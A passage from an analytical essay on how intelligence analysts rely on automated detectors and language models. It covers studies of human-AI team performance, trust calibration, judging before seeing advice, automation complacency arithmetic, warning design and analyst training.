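Outperforming an unaided person is a fairly low standard, because the machine might do even better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human-AI pairs with whichever partner did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the pairs usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better partner, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that required a decision, while results were more promising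 in tasks that involved creating something.

Human-machine pairs tended to gain when the person was the better partner and lose when the machine was. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the machine. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an example of the loss, in which participants used an aid that could be right about 93% of the time with an even threshold and saw how certain it was on each trial. They used it so poorly that their performance came close to that of the least efficient method of combining judgements the researchers had modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

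The findings in Vaccaro's review undermine the assumption that adding a reviewer always makes an output safer, but they don't justify removing the analyst wherever a detector scores better. The experiments mostly had known answers and counted errors equally, while an analyst may be there to catch one rare mistake that could start a war. The review also covered studies published between 2020 and mid-2023, so results may differ with newer systems. An agency should test the detector alone, the analyst alone and the two together on the same images. It may find that analysts improve the results in snow but worsen them on bare concrete.

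### Confidence that changes on the screen

An analyst could make better use of a detector if she knew when to doubt it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots in a motion simulator, using an aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw continual updates of its confidence. This second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

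The result is more persuasive than most because the participants were experienced professionals doing something close to their own job. It still depends on the displayed confidence being right. If a detector wrongly showed 90% confidence under heavy cloud, each update would give the analyst another reason to trust it.

Other experiments suggest that it matters which accuracy figure people are given. Schuler reports that Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people an aid's hit rate and saw no improvement in their performance. Wang and colleagues (2009) studied an aid for telling friends from enemies in combat, and found that people who were told its precision relied on it more appropriately than people who weren't. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. They still fit the arithmetic, because someone looking at a flag needs to know the aid's precision.

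Even experts find it hard to work out precision from a hit rate. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians the results of medical tests and asked how likely the patient was to have the disease. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as percentages, and in 46% when the same information came as counts of patients. An analyst might similarly find "9 of the last 100 flags here were launchers" easier to interpret than a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

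Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested warning people when they relied too much on automation. In an online simulation, 116 participants used a drone to look for potholes and chose between its automatic inspection, which got worse in bad weather, and inspecting manually. When people kept using the automatic inspection in conditions where they should have taken over, the software showed a simple cue prompting them to reconsider, which helped them correct their over-trust.

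The cue could work because the researchers had decided in advance how the weather affected the inspection. An agency needs to learn from its own tests how conditions affect its detector. With the hit rates on the launcher detector's card, software could flag that an analyst has cleared ten valleys in 25% snow cover without opening an image. It couldn't give a useful cue about a condition nobody had tested. An analyst who had good reasons for trusting the detector that day would soon resent repeated cues.

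### Language models and judging first

A language model's text often contains signs that its answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, so an agency should ask for links to the original reports before it asks for longer explanations.

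A review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs get people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

One way to make people engage with a machine's answer is to have them give their own first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 participants and an aid that wasn't a language model. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that chooses tools by asking users what they like may reject the most effective ones.

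In the aircraft experiments, everyone also had to answer before seeing the advice. That may be one reason even the public followed wrong advice fairly rarely, and the rates might be higher for an analyst who sees a box labelled "launcher" before she has looked at the image. Judging first can't work for triage, because a ranked list is meant to save her from opening all 900 sites. She could still judge first for the few images a report depends on. For a summary, she could read two or three of the source reports and note what seems important before opening the machine's paragraph.

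### Whether a better machine can be more dangerous

Several of these experiments found that people check less as a machine gets better. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, argue that this can make a more reliable system more dangerous. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The better a system becomes, the less often its supervisor sees it fail.
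2. People who rarely see a failure pay less attention.
3. A supervisor who pays less attention catches a smaller share of the failures that remain.
4. So an improvement in the machine can leave more harmful errors uncaught.

They allow that the problem fades once a machine is clearly better than people at a task, since little then depends on the supervisor.

There is some evidence for the second and third steps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. That comparison is between steady and changing accuracy, so it supports the claim about attention better than the claim about danger. The fourth step also needs arithmetic:

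errors that get through = machine errors × share that people fail to catch

Suppose a detector produces 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs and analysts catch 80% of them. Engineers then improve it (all the figures are invented):

| Detector | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Improved, same attention | 50 | 80% | 10 |
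| Improved, attention lapses | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Much improved, nobody checks | 15 | 0% | 15 |

The improved detector is worse only if the share of errors that people miss grows by a larger factor than machine errors shrink. Here the errors have halved, so the share missed would have to more than double, from 20% to above 40%. This could happen, but the claim is far from general. If analysts had caught only 20% of the old detector's errors, 80 would have got through, and the improved version would be safer even if everyone stopped checking.

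So the danger is greatest where human review used to work well and the machine has improved only moderately. An agency can check whether it is in that position by planting known errors before and after an upgrade and comparing the share that analysts catch. A lower share after the upgrade wouldn't prove that analysts had become lazy, because engineers tend to remove the obvious mistakes first. A detector that no longer confuses launchers with buses may still accept inflatable decoys, which an alert analyst would miss too.

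Using the detector more can let more errors through even if analysts remain as careful as before. If the agency responds to the improvement by processing four times as many images, the detector will make 200 errors instead of 100. If analysts still catch 80% of them, 40 will get through instead of 20.

Orders, like inattention, can lead staff to rely too heavily on an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures tell staff to accept an algorithm's output more readily than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault rather than the person at the screen. They suspect that this describes the use of Lavender more accurately than the early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide.

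### Writing the warning

The launcher detector's card sets limits on snow cover but doesn't specify what appears on the analyst's screen. "Low confidence: use caution" would be a poor message, because she couldn't tell from it what had gone wrong or what to do. A better message at the action limit might read: "Snow cover 20%. In tests at this depth, the detector missed 30 of 200 launchers. Don't report this valley as clear. Request a radar pass."

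The message gives a count instead of a percentage, and the count is of misses because she is claiming that no launchers are there. It appears when she is about to make that claim, so that someone who is only browsing images doesn't learn to dismiss it.

The screen needs a message even when no limit has been passed, or she may take a blank screen to mean that nothing is there. It could show how much of the valley the detector searched and its hit rate in the current conditions, though this would add a little clutter.

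### Training analysts as consumers

Hughes and colleagues want analysts to learn how to interpret, challenge and evaluate AI outputs, and propose that the UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy first establish what training analysts need. Analysts don't have to know how to train a neural network, but when a detector flags something, they should be able to ask how often such flags are right, under what conditions the detector was tested, and what it might have missed.

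Knowledge of AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73% overall, against 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. The trial didn't include untrained physicians, so the training may have helped somewhat, but considerable over-reliance clearly remained. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests caution about relying on training, since people with a moderate background in AI switched most readily. The curve compares different people, though, so it doesn't show how a short course would change one person's behavior.

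Practice with feedback has better support. Schuler's participants adjusted their behaviour as they learned whether each alarm had been right. But in experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, people tended to use an aid too little at first and were slow to adjust. Analysts get little feedback in real intelligence work, because they may never learn whether a reported launcher was there. Hughes and colleagues suggest letting analysts experiment with models in simulations, where the instructors know the answers.

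A single score for such an exercise can hide both an analyst's skill at spotting errors and her tendency to see errors that aren't there. Suppose a detector labels 100 images and gets 80 right. An analyst corrects 15 of its 20 mistakes but also overrules it on 15 images it had labelled correctly. She ends with 80 right, the same score as if she had accepted every label. Instructors should report the wrong outputs she accepted separately from the right ones she rejected. They should also include cases in which the detector misses something and gives no alert.

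Errors are also much more common in exercises and laboratory experiments than in routine work, and people who expect mistakes look harder for them. An agency would learn more by planting an occasional error in routine work, with a reliable way to remove it before it reaches a report.

Ministers and senior officials have less time for this. Hughes and colleagues propose giving them basic briefings on AI, and short optional ones just before major decisions that depend on it. In the tabletop exercise, the officials thought it essential to have a technical expert in the room. But those who already understood the technology led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant, who knew very little about AI, lacked the confidence to decide. The chair of such a meeting could take questions from the less technical officials before the experts settle what the discussion is about.
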